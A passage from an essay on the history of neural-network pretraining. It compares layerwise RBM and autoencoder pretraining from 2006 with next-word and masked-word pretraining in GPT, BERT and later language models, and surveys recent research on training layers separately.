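| Rectified units | no extra time per update | evidence that they help deep networks |
| Residual connections | almost no extra time per update | the idea, outside recurrent networks |
| Distorted digits, smallest network | 38 days | nothing |
| Distorted digits, largest network | 6 months | nothing |
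| Dropout on MNIST | 6 weeks | the idea |
| Deep network on Switchboard | 2.5 years per pass | nothing |
| AlexNet | 3 years or more | ImageNet |

These estimates put a limit on how much delay a detour could have caused. Nobody could have trained AlexNet before 2009, so if pretraining delayed it by distracting people, the delay was at most three years. For speech, the delay was at most four years, from the release of CUDA in 2007 to the Switchboard result of 2011. We can't put a similar limit on the time pretraining saved, because we don't know when anyone would have returned to deep networks without it.

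They also favor the detour view by assuming that a researcher in 2006 would have known which ideas to try. The 2012 review attributes AlexNet's success to about ten ingredients, including convolution, max-pooling, careful initialization, rectified units, dropout and a good learning rate schedule, and expresses the hope that future work would show which ones mattered most. If experts couldn't tell in 2012, when they had a working network to study, a researcher in 2006 would have had a hard time guessing.

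Pretraining wasn't technically necessary for the small benchmarks that made it famous, and results on the large ones couldn't have depended on it. Hinton's description of it seems most likely to fit the years in between, when pretraining gave researchers a reason to keep working on deep networks until the data and the hardware arrived.

### Pretraining in language models

LeCun and colleagues predicted in 2015 that unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term. The prediction came true first in language. That year Quoc Le, who had led the work on Google's billion-weight image network, and Andrew Dai pretrained LSTMs on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned them to classify documents. They found that pretraining made the networks train more reliably and do better on new text. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT applied the same two phases to Transformers, and nearly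 every large language model since then has started with pretraining.

The word is the same as in 2006, but much of the method is different.

| | Layerwise pretraining, 2006 | GPT and BERT, 2018 | Large language models, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | model or reconstruct the layer's input | predict the next word (GPT) or hidden words (BERT) | mostly predict the next word |
| Order of training | one layer at a time | all layers together | all layers together |
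| Unlabelled data | 60,000 images of digits | about 7,000 books (GPT), 3.3 billion words (BERT) | trillions of words |
| Purpose | starting weights for one task | starting weights for many tasks | a general model that people use directly after further training |

The objective of GPT solves a problem that troubled everyone who worked with RBMs. The probability of a text is a product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

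$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities it gives each word in turn, so three words with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3 give 0.0006. To make each factor a proper probability, the model has to sum over the tens of thousands of words in its vocabulary, whereas an RBM with 500 hidden units has to sum over $2^{500}$ terms. A language model can therefore compute its exact gradient, and its builders can measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Neither was practical with large RBMs.

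Bengio and colleagues explain the difference in their Turing lecture. Training has to make the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. With a limited set of words, one can consider all the wrong ones. There are far too many possible wrong images for that, so one has to select some, and contrastive divergence was an early way to do so.

BERT's objective is closer to the denoising autoencoder's. BERT hides 15% of the words, or pieces of words, and learns to predict them from the rest, as a denoising autoencoder does with missing pixels. The Turing lecture describes this family of methods as learning to "fill in the blanks". Unlike layerwise pretraining, BERT trains all its layers together, using the error at the top.

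Training the layers together is a large departure from 2006, when networks were pretrained because nobody could train a deep one in one go. A Transformer starts from random weights, and backpropagation adjusts every layer from the first step, as in purely supervised training. The right answer for each prediction is the next word in the text. Language models can be trained this way because of well-scaled initial weights, residual connections and better optimizers, the kinds of fixes that made layerwise pretraining unnecessary.

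Erhan and colleagues had tried to separate two benefits of pretraining, its effect on optimization and its effect on generalization. Bengio and colleagues write that the first was historically important but is now "much less relevant", while the second has proved very important in language. The experiments with few labels would suggest this, since pretraining still helped in them after rectified units and dropout were introduced. Image researchers could stop unsupervised pretraining once labelled images became plentiful, but most language tasks will never have as many labelled examples as there are pages of ordinary text.

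The lecture also repeats Hinton's 2006 argument that a label contains far less information than the data it describes. Using unlabelled data had limited benefit on MNIST because the unlabelled images were the same 60,000 as the labelled ones. In 2025 Alibaba reported pretraining its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 700,000 times the number of pixels in the MNIST training set.

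The purpose of pretraining has changed most. In 2006, fine-tuning turned a model of images into a classifier and discarded the part that could draw digits. GPT's makers still thought of pretraining as preparation for particular tasks, such as answering multiple-choice questions. Companies now train a pretrained model further on examples of good answers and with rewards, but the resulting model still produces text one word at a time. They sell this ability to generate, which Hinton and colleagues had regarded as one of the main attractions of the deep belief net.

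I hesitate to call language-model pretraining a return of the 2006 method, because next-word prediction has a separate history. The 2012 review traces neural language models to work by Bengio's group in 2003, three years before deep belief nets, and by 2011 other researchers were using learned word representations for many language tasks. Language-model pretraining could well have developed even if no one had stacked RBMs.

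Still, researchers who had worked on unsupervised pretraining for images, such as Le, carried pretraining and fine-tuning directly over to text. They also had evidence that pretraining was useful for more than one task. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team used unsupervised layerwise pretraining to win a 2011 competition on transferring what a network had learned to new tasks.

Photographs took longer, partly because of the old problem that reconstruction trains a network to reproduce unimportant details such as branches and sky. Newer methods instead take two different crops of the same photograph, or change its colours, and train the network to give both versions similar outputs, so it need not represent details that differ between them. Many also push apart the outputs for different photographs, to keep the network from giving every image the same output. The Turing lecture reports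 excellent results on standard image-recognition benchmarks using only a linear classifier on top of such features.

### Training layers separately today

Layer-by-layer training itself survives mainly as a research topic. It appeals to people who want to save memory, since backpropagation has to store every layer's activity until the error signal comes back, and to those who doubt that the brain could carry out backpropagation. Hinton, who shares this doubt, ended his Nobel lecture by saying he still hopes the brain will turn out to learn partly by unlearning during sleep, as a Boltzmann machine does.

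Most of the recent work on layerwise training uses labels. In 2019, Eugene Belilovsky and colleagues trained an 11-layer convolutional network on ImageNet one layer at a time and matched the accuracy of training all its layers together. In 2006, Bengio's group had suspected that layerwise training with labels did poorly because each layer discarded information that later layers would need. Belilovsky and colleagues got better results when they gave each new layer a deeper temporary classifier, which fits that explanation because a deeper classifier can use information that a shallow one can't.

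In 2025 Yee Whye Teh, who had introduced deep belief nets with Hinton and Osindero, worked with Qinyu Li and Razvan Pascanu to train networks in which no layer gets an error signal from another. Each layer receives the image and a noisy version of its label, and learns on its own to remove the noise. To classify a new image, the network starts from pure noise and each layer removes some of it. On MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs, this did about as well as ordinary backpropagation through the same kind of network. Those are still small benchmarks, and methods that did well on MNIST have a mixed record on larger ones.
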